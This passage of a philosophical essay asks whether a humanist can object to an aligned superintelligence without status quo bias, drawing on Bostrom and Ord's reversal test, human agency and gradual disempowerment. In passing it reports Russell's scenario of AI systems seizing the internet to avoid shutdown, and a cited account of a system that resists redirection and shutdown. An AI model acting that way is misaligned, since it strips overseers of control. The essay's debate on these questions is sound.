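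The remaining option is to drop the objection, which means giving up only the judgment that a world with an aligned superintelligence would be worse on the whole. The objector can still oppose every actual project because nobody knows how to align the system, or because one company would keep the benefits. She can also appeal to a deontological constraint, perhaps that nobody may hand over control of the world without the consent of the people living in it, even if they would be better off. Bostrom and Ord's test does not address such constraints. But on any of these grounds, it is harder to argue that superintelligence should never be built, since engineers might one day solve the safety problem and people might consent.

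Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that can serve as reasons for stopping: evolutionary adaptation, transition costs, risk and a person-affecting view. The first two seem to apply quite differently when the extra intelligence belongs to machines, and the last two raise other problems.

### Are people adapted to being the most capable?

Bostrom and Ord accept the argument from evolution for the size of the heart, but they give four reasons why it fails for intelligence:

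- Our environment has changed. A sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now that chocolate is always within reach. Modern life also rewards reading and abstract reasoning far more than life on the savanna did.
- Some of the old trade-offs no longer matter. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now easy to get and doctors can perform caesareans.
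- Evolution may never have found the improvement. Some traits need several mutations at once and are useless or harmful until they are complete, whereas a genetic engineer can start from the goal and work backwards.
- The traits that spread people's genes are not always the ones that make their lives go well. A capacity for plunder and cruelty may once have been adaptive.

The original argument does not apply to machines, since natural selection did not set the amount of computing in the world. An objector would have to argue instead that human values and institutions have adapted to a world where humans are the most capable agents. For example, voters can tell, at least roughly, whether a government has done well. A good barrister can expose a bad expert by asking questions. Much of the satisfaction people get from work depends on somebody needing them to do it. All of this might fail if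 a system could out-think everyone, however well it behaved.

Some of Bostrom and Ord's replies also work against this version. One is that our social environment has already changed, because people live among states and large companies that can do far more than any individual. But these organisations consist of people, who understand their own part of the work and can resign, leak documents or go on strike. The reply about trade-offs is stronger. Bostrom and Ord observe that people who write tax codes have to balance how well the rules work against how hard they are to learn, and much of political life is a compromise of this kind. Citizens leave most decisions to representatives partly because nobody has time to study everything. If they had an honest adviser with the time to do so, they might decide more for themselves.

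Their other two replies are less convincing here. A genetic engineer can work backwards from a goal such as better memory, but people disagree about what their institutions are for. The superintelligence would also be the designer best able to improve those institutions, and the objector is worried about giving it that role. And while natural selection operates without regard to human happiness, people built courts and parliaments at least partly to make their lives better, and have spent centuries correcting them.

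People fitted their institutions to the level of intelligence they had, but they did not choose that level, so the good fit does not show that the level is right. If people could adapt their institutions to life with a superintelligence, the objection is really about the burden of adapting them. If they couldn't, the objector has to say which institutions or values would be beyond repair.

Both sides can use research on supervising AI. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes methods that break the evaluation of a system's behaviour into smaller tasks, so that people can combine their judgments even when the system pursues complex goals on a vast scale. In one of these methods, recursive reward modelling, developers train the system to help its human instructor better define the system's goals. This looks like the beginning of an institution for dealing with agents more capable than ourselves.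 But the supervisor would rely on help from the system under supervision, which an objector could reasonably call a loss of independence.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay written against Bostrom and Ord, uses the argument from adaptation differently, to defend the dislike of change itself as an evolved instinct. Our ancestors could rarely foresee the indirect effects of doing something new, so they usually did better by sticking with what had worked. On this view, people who cannot explain their reluctance may still be right to feel it. The essay also argues that the parts of human life are too closely connected for anyone to judge such an instinct by looking at one parameter at a time.

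This is a fair warning against treating the lack of a reason as proof of a mistake, though Bostrom and Ord say only that it is a reason to suspect one. The warning does little to support a humanist's claim that superintelligence should never be built. The essay compares the instinct to a natural caution that favours slow change over rapid change, which would support delay rather than a permanent ban. It is also unclear which pattern is the established one. Humans have always been the most capable agents, but for several centuries they have also kept adding to the intelligence at work in the world, and stopping would break that pattern.

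### Would people pay the cost once or for ever?

Enhancement would have transition costs, as switching to the metric system would for the United States. Bostrom and Ord say that schools might have to rewrite their curricula, governments might want more complex rules, some games would become too easy, and ordinary parents might have trouble with unusually clever children. They reply that people would go through the transition once and enjoy the benefits permanently. Schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, new games are easy to invent, and plenty of clever children already have less clever parents.

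Many of the problems superintelligence would cause would also come from the transition, such as having to retrain workers and rewrite laws. Hurt pride may be another. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". But people who had always lived with such machines might not feel humbled.

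The humanist objector is worried about a lasting loss. The gap between clever children and their parents is temporary because the children grow up and take over, but people living beside a superintelligence would never take over from it. If premise 2 of the humanist argument is right, and people would lose most of their human-scale agency, each new generation would suffer the same loss.

Suppose the change brings a one-off loss C, a yearly benefit b and a yearly loss s from being subordinate. After T years, the change has been worthwhile if (b − s) × T is greater than C. When s is zero, the benefits will outweigh any one-off loss if they last long enough, which is Bostrom and Ord's reply. When s is as large as b, the change never becomes worthwhile.

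So the reply about one-off costs fails if subordination is permanent and bad enough. But the objector then loses the main advantage of arguing from transition costs, which is that she can agree the new arrangement would be better and still decline to switch. She now has to claim that s is at least as large as b, meaning that life beside a superintelligence would be no better than life today, even after everyone had settled in. That is very nearly the third premise of the humanist argument, that nothing could make up for the loss, so she has restated her objection without giving a new reason for it.

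Bostrom makes a similar assumption about costs when he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient faces one great danger and then, with luck, has many years of better health. A humanist objector would compare it to treatment that saves the patient's life but requires her to stay in the hospital permanently and let the doctors run her affairs. Many patients would still accept, but those who refused would not be making a mistake about one-off costs. Bostrom's model can represent their view because it has separate weights for the quality of life before and after the change, and they would set the second well below the first.

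The double reversal test, which is also meant to deal with transition costs, works less well for machines. Suppose that poison in the water has dulled everybody's thinking and people build an aligned superintelligence to keep the hospitals running. Years later, the poison clears. People can now return to the old level of intelligence by switching off the machine instead of adding more poison, and a humanist objector can say without absurdity that they should. If she would rather leave it on, that may be because the hospitals have come to depend on it, so switching it off would have transition costs of its own. Those costs are a reason to keep the system, but not to build one in a world without poison.

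The EA Forum page describes a simpler exercise: imagine that the proposed change has already happened, and ask whether to reverse it. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each applied this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users whatever experiences they like. Most people say they would not plug in. Kolber and Greene suspected that most people would also refuse to unplug if they were already connected, and later experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers largely supported this.

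We can similarly imagine people whose families have lived beside an aligned superintelligence for generations. If they would keep it and people today would refuse to build it, at least one group may simply prefer what it is used to. The objector will probably reply that people who have never run their own affairs cannot know what they are missing. She may be right, but people today have never lived without disease and ageing, so they have the same difficulty. Her own reluctance to build a superintelligence therefore cannot show which group is mistaken.

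## Does it matter whose intelligence increases?

The reversal argument for superintelligence adds human and machine intelligence together, which a humanist objector can refuse to do. In Bostrom and Ord's case, the people who take the treatment become cleverer. When a company builds a superintelligence, people stay as clever as they were, but a much cleverer agent now exists alongside them. A patient waiting for a vaccine may not care about this difference, but it probably should matter to anyone wondering who will make the decisions in fifty years.

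### The tribe and the gorillas

Bostrom and Ord answer people who think enhancement is too risky with their example of a tribe of *Australopithecus* deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen what it would gain, so Bostrom and Ord treat uncertainty about the results as a strong consideration in favour of enhancement. They add that a more intelligent population would be better at anticipating and averting threats such as pandemics.

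Clarke objects that the tribe could not have foreseen the harms either. It would have known nothing of the epidemics that spread through cities, or of the slavery and mass killing that modern humans have organised. He accepts that modern humans live much longer than *Australopithecus* did, which clearly counts in favour of enhancement. But he sees no good reason to think that the tribe would be happier, because people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as those in industrial ones. That comparison is only between modern humans, so it is very weak evidence about *Australopithecus*. But he is right that if the tribe can see neither the benefits nor the harms, its ignorance alone is not a reason to go ahead.

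Even so, the tribe gains one advantage however things turn out: it becomes clever enough to understand what has happened. Its descendants may catch cholera in their cities, but they will also work out that they need sewers. Bostrom and Ord make a related comparison with children, whose minds change enormously as they grow up, though nobody thinks that growing up is bad for them.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of what can happen to one species when another becomes more intelligent. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. A Cato Institute review quotes his conclusion that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell thinks people may end up in the same position. What he calls the gorilla problem is "whether humans can maintain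 their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

Both stories describe the same growth in human intelligence, so we can't tell them apart by looking only at how much intelligence the world contains. The tribe's descendants gained that intelligence, while gorillas stayed roughly as they were and lost control of what would happen to them.

In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct, because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons. The chimpanzees will never overcome this ignorance, whereas the tribe would have overcome its own by becoming cleverer. People living beside a superintelligence might be in as bad a position as the chimpanzees, unless the system could explain its actions in terms they could follow.

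The humanist objector can't use the gorilla story unchanged, because writers often use it to warn about misaligned AI. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), for example, cites it when describing a disaster in which a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every field pursues a goal that almost everyone opposes, and nobody can redirect it or shut it down. Assuming alignment removes the hostile goal and the resistance to shutdown. In the corresponding version of the gorilla story, humans would leave the gorillas' forests standing and treat their illnesses. The gorillas would be much better off than real gorillas, but how they lived would still depend on what humans chose to do.

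Gorillas also can't tell anyone what they want, whereas an aligned superintelligence would by definition act on what people wanted on reflection. So the gorilla story shows that a large rise in intelligence can be bad for those who do not share in it, but not whether an aligned system would be bad for people in this way.

### Which quantity goes up?

Suppose that, on an imaginary scale, all human thinking counts for 10 and all machine thinking counts for 1, for a total of 11. If companies build a superintelligence that raises the machine figure to 1,000, the total rises to 1,010. Enhancing people until the human figure reaches 1,009, while machines stay at 1, would give the same total. Machines would be 990 ahead of people in the first case and 1,008 behind in the second.

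These figures do not show who is in control, because a very capable system might leave every decision to people. Russell's remarks about mathematics illustrate how the quantities can diverge. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he said that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within a few days, and that humans would no longer lead the subject. If he is right, mathematicians are no less able than before and the world has much more mathematical ability, but people have fallen behind AI. People could still decide which problems are worth solving.

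Russell made these remarks at a summit where, as Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports, he also said that access to more intelligence could give us "a better civilisation" if we set aside the problem of control. There is nothing inconsistent in welcoming more intelligence while fearing the loss of control, since these are different parameters. The result of the reversal test depends on which one we choose:

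| Parameter | Reversed question | A humanist's probable answer | Is her position awkward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human intelligence | Would it be better if people were less intelligent? | No | Only if she also opposes making people cleverer |
| Total intelligence at work in the world | Would it be better if people and machines together did less thinking, or did it worse? | No | Yes, until she explains what goes wrong on the way to superintelligence |
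| Intelligence of the most capable agent | Would it be better if the most capable agent were less capable? | No for a medical research institute, perhaps yes for an overbearing state or company | Somewhat |
| Gap between that agent and ordinary people | Would it be better if the gap were narrower? | Yes, provided that narrowing it hurts nobody | No |
| Human share of control | Would it be better if people made more of the decisions that shape the world? | Yes | No |

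The original reversal test concerns average human intelligence, which a superintelligence need not change. A humanist who would take a pill to improve her memory can therefore oppose superintelligence without contradicting herself. A critic who opposes both human enhancement and superintelligence has two positions to defend, and Bostrom and Ord's arguments apply only to the first.

Total intelligence causes the humanist the most trouble, but it is also the vaguest term. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding complains that people who discuss superintelligence use "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability and then, without noticing, to mean the ability to achieve any kind of goal. He points out that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy.

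Vinding also argues that machines have been superhuman at many tasks for decades, and that so far this has made people better at achieving their own goals. He was writing when Go and chess programs were among the most impressive examples of AI, so his "so far" excludes a good deal of later progress. But the humanist can use his distinction to answer that wanting people to achieve more with the help of machines does not commit her to wanting a cleverer agent that acts for them.

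The intelligence of the most capable agent is harder for the humanist to judge, because today that agent is probably a large organisation. She may wish some organisations were less capable, but probably because she distrusts what they do. Alignment would remove that reason, so she would need another one to object to an aligned superintelligence.

Russell's phrase "supremacy and autonomy" covers the last two rows. Supremacy depends on the gap in ability, and autonomy depends on the share of control. People can lose supremacy without losing autonomy. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years, yet people still decide whether to play, whom to play and what the rules are. If a gap in ability never reduced people's control, many humanists would probably tolerate it.

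### After the toxin fades

The double reversal test works less well for machines because people can switch a machine off. A numerical example helps show what they would return to if they did. Suppose the scientists in the poisoned water story have no gene therapy, but can build an aligned artificial system that does as much thinking as the toxin removes. People's thinking starts at 100, and the toxin reduces it by 10.

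| Stage | People | System | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toxin | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Toxin, no system | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Toxin, with the system | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Toxin gone, system kept | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Toxin gone, system retired | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When the toxin arrives, most people would agree to build the system. A humanist might hesitate, because the system would return only the total to 100, while people would stay at 90 and a machine would do some of their work. But the hospitals have to stay open, so she can accept the system as an emergency measure.

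Years later, as the toxin fades, the total will rise to 110 unless somebody prevents it. Keeping people poisoned would hold it at 100, but this is as absurd as it was in the original story. People could instead retire the system and take back the work, which would damage nobody's brain and restore every figure in the first row. The people in Bostrom and Ord's story did not have this choice because their therapy was permanent.

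People sometimes make a similar choice. A woman who falls ill might give her son power of attorney over her money. When she recovers, she may want to manage it herself again, even if he is a better investor and has never done anything she would object to. Others in her position would leave him in charge. But we would not think her absurd for taking over, and we would certainly not conclude that she wanted to be ill.

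The double reversal test supports an intervention only if people would not undo it once the threat has gone. If a humanist would retire the system at that point, her answer does not commit her to building one in a world without the toxin. The same is true in Bostrom and Ord's series of disasters, each with a new poison and a new therapy. Intelligence rises much higher in their series because the therapies are permanent and their effects add up. If people retire the system after each disaster, there is no lasting increase, even after ten disasters. A humanist who would keep the system after the first disaster has accepted one that does a tenth as much thinking as people do, which is far from a superintelligence.

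A defender of superintelligence should ask what happens to the patients. Suppose that the system and the recovered researchers, working together, would find cures for diseases that kill a hundred thousand people a year. Retiring the system would lose those cures, just as poisoning the researchers would. The poisoning is wrong partly because it harms the researchers, and retirement avoids that harm. But it is also wrong because fewer patients get better, and retirement has the same effect. The humanist could keep the parts of the system that help researchers under their own direction and retire the parts that make decisions for people. But if the cures depend on the whole system, she has to say that returning the work to humans is worth those deaths.

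The defender can also change what the machine does. If the toxin had only made people bad at arithmetic, and they had started using calculators, nobody would throw the calculators away once the water was clean. Going back to doing sums by hand would be pointless, but people might have reason to take back the running of a city, even from a machine that had run it well. This example may help the humanist more than the defender, because it suggests that people who want to retire a machine care more about who makes the decisions than about the amount of intelligence.

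Retiring the system might also become too harmful. Russell, in Mint, imagines AI systems taking over the internet to avoid being switched off, and says that shutting down the internet to stop them could cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. His figures don't apply to peacefully retiring an aligned system, which would not fight back. But if it had run the world's supply chains for thirty years and nobody else remembered how, switching it off could still be a disaster. The humanist accepted the system as an emergency measure on the understanding that people could take the work back. If they can't, she has good reason to be more careful about accepting it in the first place.

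### Can an objector escape by renaming the parameter?

The table makes the test look easy to pass. An objector who gets into difficulty over total intelligence can escape it by saying that she really cares about the human share of control. If she may do this whenever she likes, nobody need ever fail the test, because almost any change reduces some quantity that its opponents would be happy to increase. An opponent of human enhancement could say that he cares about the proportion of thinking that people do with unmodified brains, and that he would gladly see it rise. Someone who disliked the spread of writing could have said the same about the proportion of knowledge that people carried in their heads.

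Supporters of a change can also choose the parameter that favors their side. Someone who wants to build superintelligence will probably choose total intelligence, because that parameter makes the humanist position look worst. The ambiguity that Vinding describes even lets a supporter switch parameters while still using the word "intelligence". The supporter asks the objector whether she would like the world to have less intelligence, meaning less ability to cure diseases. When she says no, he concludes that she ought to want a cleverer artificial agent.

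Bostrom and Ord give no rule for choosing the parameter, but in one case they take it from the critics. Some opponents of germ-line therapy, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, say it would give the present generation too much control over the next. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics about control rather than intelligence, namely whether parents should have less control than they now have through choices such as when to have children, whether to screen embryos and how to bring children up.

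That example suggests that the parameter in a reversal test must be the one named in the objector's reasons, though Bostrom and Ord do not propose this rule. If she says that superintelligence would make life worse because people would no longer run their own affairs, we should ask whether it would be better for people to run more of their affairs than they do now, not whether they would be better off less intelligent. If she says instead that too much intelligence of any kind makes people miserable, then total intelligence is the right parameter, and she has to say whether less of it would be better.

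The objector might give a reason only because it passes the test. We can check by imagining a superintelligence that does not affect the parameter she names. If she says she cares about the human share of control, but would still object to a system that left every important decision with people, she has some other reason, and we should apply the test to that one. We can also check her reason against smaller cases. Someone who wants people to make more of the decisions should be unhappy when a bank lets a program refuse loans and no employee can overrule it. If she doesn't mind, she probably cares less about control than she says.

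The rule also needs an exception for anyone whose stated reason is that the world should stay close to how it is now. By that measure the present is automatically best, whatever it is like. Accepting "closeness to the present" as a parameter would mean accepting the preference the test is supposed to question.

An objector who names the right parameter must still weigh it against other things. Bostrom and Ord consider an enhancement that only the wealthy can afford, which some critics oppose because it would increase inequality. They ask whether it would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. That would reduce inequality, but hardly anyone would want it. So it seems that the harm of a small loss of intelligence among the rich outweighs the benefit of greater equality. By the same reasoning, a small rise in their intelligence should do enough good to justify the extra inequality.

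A supporter of superintelligence can ask in the same way whether we should make today's software slightly worse, so that people have to make a few more decisions themselves. Let B(m) be the benefit people get from machines of intelligence m, and let L(m) be the harm from losing control to them. If the objector thinks a slight fall in m would be bad overall, she must think B is now rising faster than L. Then a slight increase in m should be good overall, even if she cares a great deal about control. But this comparison holds only near today's level. L could start to rise much faster as machines approach the point where they no longer need people to decide anything. The objector can therefore welcome better software next year and still reject superintelligence.

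Bostrom and Ord remark in a footnote that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human modification. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience thinking about changes to it. People may also be less biased about control, because they have argued about who should make decisions for as long as they have had governments, and have tried many arrangements. But they have almost no experience sharing decisions with a machine more intelligent than themselves, so some of their judgments about that may be no better than their judgments about enhancement.

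An objection can also pass the reversal test, if the right parameter is chosen, and still be a bad one. In 1900, an opponent of votes for women could have objected that they would reduce men's share of political control. If he also wanted to take away the votes that some women already had in local elections, he was not defending the status quo, so his objection would have passed. His mistake was to think that men's share of control was worth protecting. A humanist who objects that superintelligence would reduce humans' share of control has to explain why that share is worth protecting when men's was not.

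## Is human agency, not intelligence, the thing to preserve?

The man who opposed votes for women in 1900 was protecting men's power over women. Women had lives to run just as men did, yet they had no part in making the laws they lived under. When they got the vote, men's share of control fell, but far more people had a say in their own government. A humanist who wants people to have a say in how they live can therefore welcome women's suffrage and oppose superintelligence. If a superintelligence took over decisions, people would lose some of that say, and no excluded group would gain any.

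This answer assumes that the system has no interests. If it did, excluding it from decisions might uncomfortably resemble what the man wanted in 1900. The humanist can reply that nobody wrongs a machine by never building it, but that reply wouldn't apply once one existed.

So she wants to preserve human-scale agency. She does not mind whether the amount of intelligence in the world rises or falls, provided that people keep that agency.

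### What does agency consist of?

Suppose that a town floods every few winters, and its residents have to choose between building a wall and moving the lowest streets uphill. They have human-scale agency over the matter if four things are true:

- They make the decision themselves, or they choose the people who make it and can dismiss them.
- They understand what they are choosing, including roughly why the wall costs so much and what it will do to the villages downstream.
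- They can contest the decision by objecting, appealing or campaigning, and objectors sometimes win.
- Their efforts make a difference, so that if they had all stayed at home, things would have turned out otherwise.

People can lose any one of these and keep the rest. A tenant may understand why her landlord is selling the building but have no way to object. Children who run a pretend shop make every decision in it, but those decisions don't affect what the family eats for dinner. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI system repeatedly gives him good advice. He could see that the system was getting him what he wanted but not understand how, and he might end up doing little more than clicking to approve.

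Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define the loss of agency as the removal of people's power to control their present and future social, political and economic goals. They think acting effectively requires being able to predict the results of one's actions and to change the world. These abilities roughly correspond to understanding a decision and making a difference. They warn that people could lose agency without noticing, because technology might cause more and more of what they do while they still feel in charge. If so, surveys that ask people whether they feel in control of their lives won't show how much agency they have.

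Mitelut and colleagues consider agency necessary for well-being. But they allow in a footnote that a safe AI system that selected people's goals for them might do more for their well-being than one that pursued the goals people had chosen. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the system selected goals that left people with plenty of agency.

If agency matters only because people who run their own affairs tend to get better results, a system that got even better results would make it unnecessary. The humanist therefore has to hold that agency is also good in itself. That is an ordinary belief. For example, a woman writing her mother's eulogy may know that a professional would write a better one and still want to do it herself.

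### Living beside the Minds

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) defends this sort of value using Iain Banks's novels about the Culture, a society about eleven thousand years old. Its citizens live in perfect health for around four hundred years and have almost anything they ask for. Well-meaning superintelligences called Minds run its ships and population centres. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends agents out to improve less advanced civilisations.

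Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same problem as Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's story, four children fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her, and he could have led the armies without them. The Culture's good works are like the children's part in the war, since a Mind could do them better and faster. Yudkowsky says that people need "a destiny to make for themselves", and that the Minds should stay off their playing field while they make it.

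Yudkowsky suggests comparing two worlds with the same technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom, one with Minds and one without. Someone who prefers the world without Minds must think that their presence makes a world worse. In the essay, an imaginary enthusiast protests that nobody could take away the Minds and keep the wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the enthusiast has admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil.

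That is a fair point, but a necessary evil may be well worth accepting. A person's answer can show that she values agency without showing how much, but the third premise of the humanist argument requires that nothing could make up for losing it. Readers who have never met a Mind may also just be choosing the world they are used to.

Yudkowsky does not rule out creating minds smarter than our own. He wants people alive today to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for good lives, and then to decide how to populate the galaxy. In the meantime, he argues, the first superintelligence should lack conscious experience, partly so that it doesn't take over as the main character in humanity's story.

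A humanist objector will probably find this precaution too weak, because a system with no inner life could still make the decisions that people used to make, in terms they couldn't follow.

The Minds could try to leave people something to do. In *David Udell's Shortform*, a collection of short online posts, Udell considers a "preserve of unexplored math or unresolved evil" but thinks it would defeat its own purpose, because rescuing people is not really benevolent if you had to ask for the danger to remain, and a discovery isn't pioneering if a machine had to take care not to spoil it for you. Udell also thinks life could have plenty of meaning if it is enough to do something significant within one's own patch of culture.

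Whether human agency is the thing to preserve depends on the kind of agency. A daughter's eulogy for a parent would be worth writing even if a superintelligence could write one, because part of its value is that she wrote it. A malaria vaccine is valuable because it prevents deaths. If a superintelligence withheld the formula so that a scientist could work on it herself, she would be wasting her time, and people would die while she worked. So people could keep agency over their own lives alongside a superintelligence more easily than agency over their common future, and the humanist argument rests mainly on the second.

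### Asking for a larger share

If the humanist's concern is the human share of control, she would welcome a larger share than people have now, so she passes the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord allow that Michael Sandel may pass in a similar way, by wanting parents to have less influence over their children's traits.

When she talks about the share of decisions humans make, she should count only decisions that shape people's lives. If robots started mining a planet around another star, machines would make a larger share of all the decisions in the universe, but nobody on Earth would have lost anything.

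Counting decisions by species also gives the wrong answer about dictatorships. Under a dictator who uses no computers, humans make 100% of the political decisions, yet hardly anyone has any agency over how the country is run. If the humanist cares about agency, the relevant measure is the share of decisions shaping people's lives that those people make themselves, alone or together.

People's influence over the economy can also shrink while they become able to do more. Suppose people now make 90 of every 100 important economic decisions, and in a much larger economy they would make 300 of every 10,000. They would make more decisions than before, but their share would fall from 90% to 3%. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this relative disempowerment. People might stay rich or get richer while losing influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment,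 by contrast, they would struggle to meet even basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the relative kind would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life ever fell below today's. They reason that humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen, and that nearly all economic activity might eventually serve purposes irrelevant to people. An aligned superintelligence would by definition not spend the world's resources on such purposes. The humanist can therefore use only part of their argument, and has to add that it matters who directs the resources even when they go where people would have wanted.

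### The price of passing

A humanist can easily pass the reversal test by saying that humans should have a larger share of control, but to mean it, they must also object to losses of control that have already happened.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, accepts this kind of uncomfortable consequence. Defenders of enhancement point out that parents already pay for private schools, tutors, piano lessons and tennis camps, and ask why genetic enhancement should be any different. Sandel agrees that it is not very different in spirit, but concludes that something is wrong with high-pressure parenting too. He criticises parents bent on making champions of their children or managing every step of their school careers, and worries about healthy students who take stimulants to do better in exams.

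The humanist has to be just as consistent about bureaucracies. A man's disability benefit stops, the letter cites a regulation he can't find, and the official he phones can neither explain the decision nor change it. The man had no part in the decision, can't understand or contest it, and can't change the outcome. If the humanist accepts this but would be outraged if a computer had written the letter, she is defending control by human beings in general, which doesn't help this man.

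Markets are a less clear case. Nobody votes on the price of bread or on whether a town's last factory closes. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy and that labour has received about 60% of output for over a century. People also steer markets on purpose when they strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for an industry they dislike. On this account, algorithms have taken over a small part of economic choice, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations, while individuals still guide most of it. A humanist could therefore say that markets have taken less agency from people than it seems, though she would still have to care that the town had no vote on its factory.

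Aguirre partly accepts this consequence. He complains that individuals have to negotiate alone with "vast (AI powered) corporate and bureaucratic machines", and he wants AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. He also suggests software that would let residents hold a conversation with their whole city, drawing on the experiences and hopes of millions of people. These proposals would give people more control than they have today. He also objects to superintelligence for reasons other than danger. Even in the best outcome, he writes, machines would think, plan, decide and create for us, and we would be like spoiled children. He would, however, let humanity go further after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety.

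The humanist can consistently accept some losses of control. For example, she can be glad that airline passengers don't vote on the order in which planes land. But she should still count the loss of control as a drawback, and give it the same weight whether people are about to lose control or could get it back.

Status quo bias could still affect the humanist here, even though she has passed the reversal test. Suppose one town plans its bus routes with software that nobody on the council understands, while a similar town plans them at a public meeting. The software makes the average journey five minutes shorter. If she would fight to keep the software out of the second town but wouldn't bother to remove it from the first, and switching would be easy in both, then she values control more when people have it than when they have lost it, much like the students who wouldn't trade their mugs.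 Someone who would sacrifice almost nothing to recover the control people gave up to bureaucracies and software, but says that no benefit could justify giving up more, is probably overestimating the next loss. She could answer that the next loss would be far larger and might be irreversible, which is a good answer if true.

### Why keep agency at its present scale?

Some humanists may instead use "human-scale" to mean that agency should stay about as large as it is now, with people living some eighty years, governing countries of the present size and making choices that an ordinary adult can follow. But this is a level of agency, so the reversal test applies to it as it did to intelligence. If these humanists think it would be bad for people to understand and shape much less than they do now, they need to explain why it would also be bad for people to understand and shape more.

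There is little historical reason to think that people today have the ideal amount of agency. A medieval farm labourer usually could not read a contract or choose who governed him, and he had good reason to fear that an infected cut would kill him. People gained their present powers through schooling, elections and medicine, and nobody set the current level by asking how much agency was best. It would be surprising if people had reached the right amount just as companies began trying to build superintelligence.

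Sandel gives a reason why more agency might be worse. He worries that enhancement reflects "hyperagency", his term for an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He considers this a bigger problem than any erosion of agency. He thinks we may come to regret the responsibility that comes with more control. A coach who now blames a basketball player for being out of position may one day blame him for being too short. People who believed they had made their own talents might also feel less obliged to help the less talented.

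However, Sandel objects to some of the control that parents already have, so he is not defending the present scale either. He says that curing disease honours nature and lets people's abilities flourish, so he does not want people to submit to whatever nature sends them. A humanist who agrees with him has to say precisely what larger share she wants people to have. She can want them to make more of the decisions that somebody has to make and also to leave more of the world alone.

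A decision could also be called "human-scale" if the people who have to make it can understand it, whatever its size. This definition is better because it does not depend on today's level of anything. A villager in 1400 might have understood a decision about where to graze sheep, and much cleverer people might understand one about how to manage a climate. Simplifying decisions would help people understand them, but so would making people better at understanding, so a humanist who defends agency on this basis has no reason to want people to stay as they are. She could reply that beyond a certain size no decision can be anybody's own, but she would need evidence that such a threshold exists.

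### Does equality give a natural stopping point?

Bostrom and Ord's example of the person of average welfare seems to show how one can defend a fixed level without bias. Any change to her welfare makes society less equal, so someone who cares about equality can object to both an increase and a decrease without relying on coincidence. The humanist might hope to defend equal standing among agents in the same way. People can argue and bargain with one another as equals partly because nobody is far more capable than everyone else, as a superintelligence would be.

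If inequality of power between people and machines is bad whichever side has more, it is least bad when the most powerful machine has as much power as a typical person. Machines are still well below that level, if power means being able to decide what happens to others. On this view, we should make machines more powerful until they are our equals, which few humanists want.

They can avoid it by saying that weak machines do not count. A kettle has far less power than its owner, and nobody thinks this unjust, because a kettle has no moral standing. Inequality is then zero for every value of m up to p and appears only when m exceeds p. This sets a ceiling at p and allows any amount of progress below it, but it doesn't make today's level the best one. A ceiling is more useful than an optimum to a humanist who wants to stop short of superintelligence without freezing technology.

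But the ceiling depends on power, not intelligence. Citizens have one vote each, even though their abilities differ greatly, and the cleverest has no right to overrule the rest. A superintelligence that people could always overrule would not necessarily have power over them, so the humanist still has to show that people could not really overrule it or would stop trying.

The best level of welfare for each person, as far as equality is concerned, also rises when everyone's welfare rises. If three people each have a welfare of 5 and all rise to 8, they remain equal, and the best level for each is now 8. Equality gives us a reason to object when one agent gets far ahead of the others, but not when everyone rises together, so someone who opposes superintelligence on this ground can't use it to oppose enhancement that everyone can have.

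### Would more intelligence give people more agency?

A supporter of superintelligence can accept that agency is what matters and argue that more intelligence would give people more of it. The residents of the flooded town would decide better if they understood rivers better. Literacy and schooling have helped people understand decisions and contest them, and it would be odd to value agency but distrust intelligence, which has done the most to increase it.

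This argument works well for a person's own intelligence, and fairly well for tools that help her understand and act, but less well for a separate agent that understands and acts in her place. If every resident learns hydrology, they will be able to follow the debate about the wall, but if one brilliant engineer arrives, they may just do what she tells them. People also have to predict what others will do, so a neighbour who becomes more intelligent can make my plans less reliable unless he explains himself. The supporter therefore can't use the benefits of education to show that a superintelligence would give people more agency. He needs to show that it would teach them and answer to them, as well as get things right.

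A stronger reply to the humanist is that disease and poverty take away agency. A man with severe dementia can hardly make decisions, and a girl who spends hours every day fetching water has little time left to shape her future. Bostrom and Ord mention curing diseases and relieving poverty among the plain benefits of greater intelligence, and the humanist can't dismiss these as mere comfort, because they are gains in agency. Aguirre admits that keeping to AI tools would mean waiting longer for cures, and that this is a real drawback. But he thinks we owe it to ourselves to let people try first, with those tools to help them.

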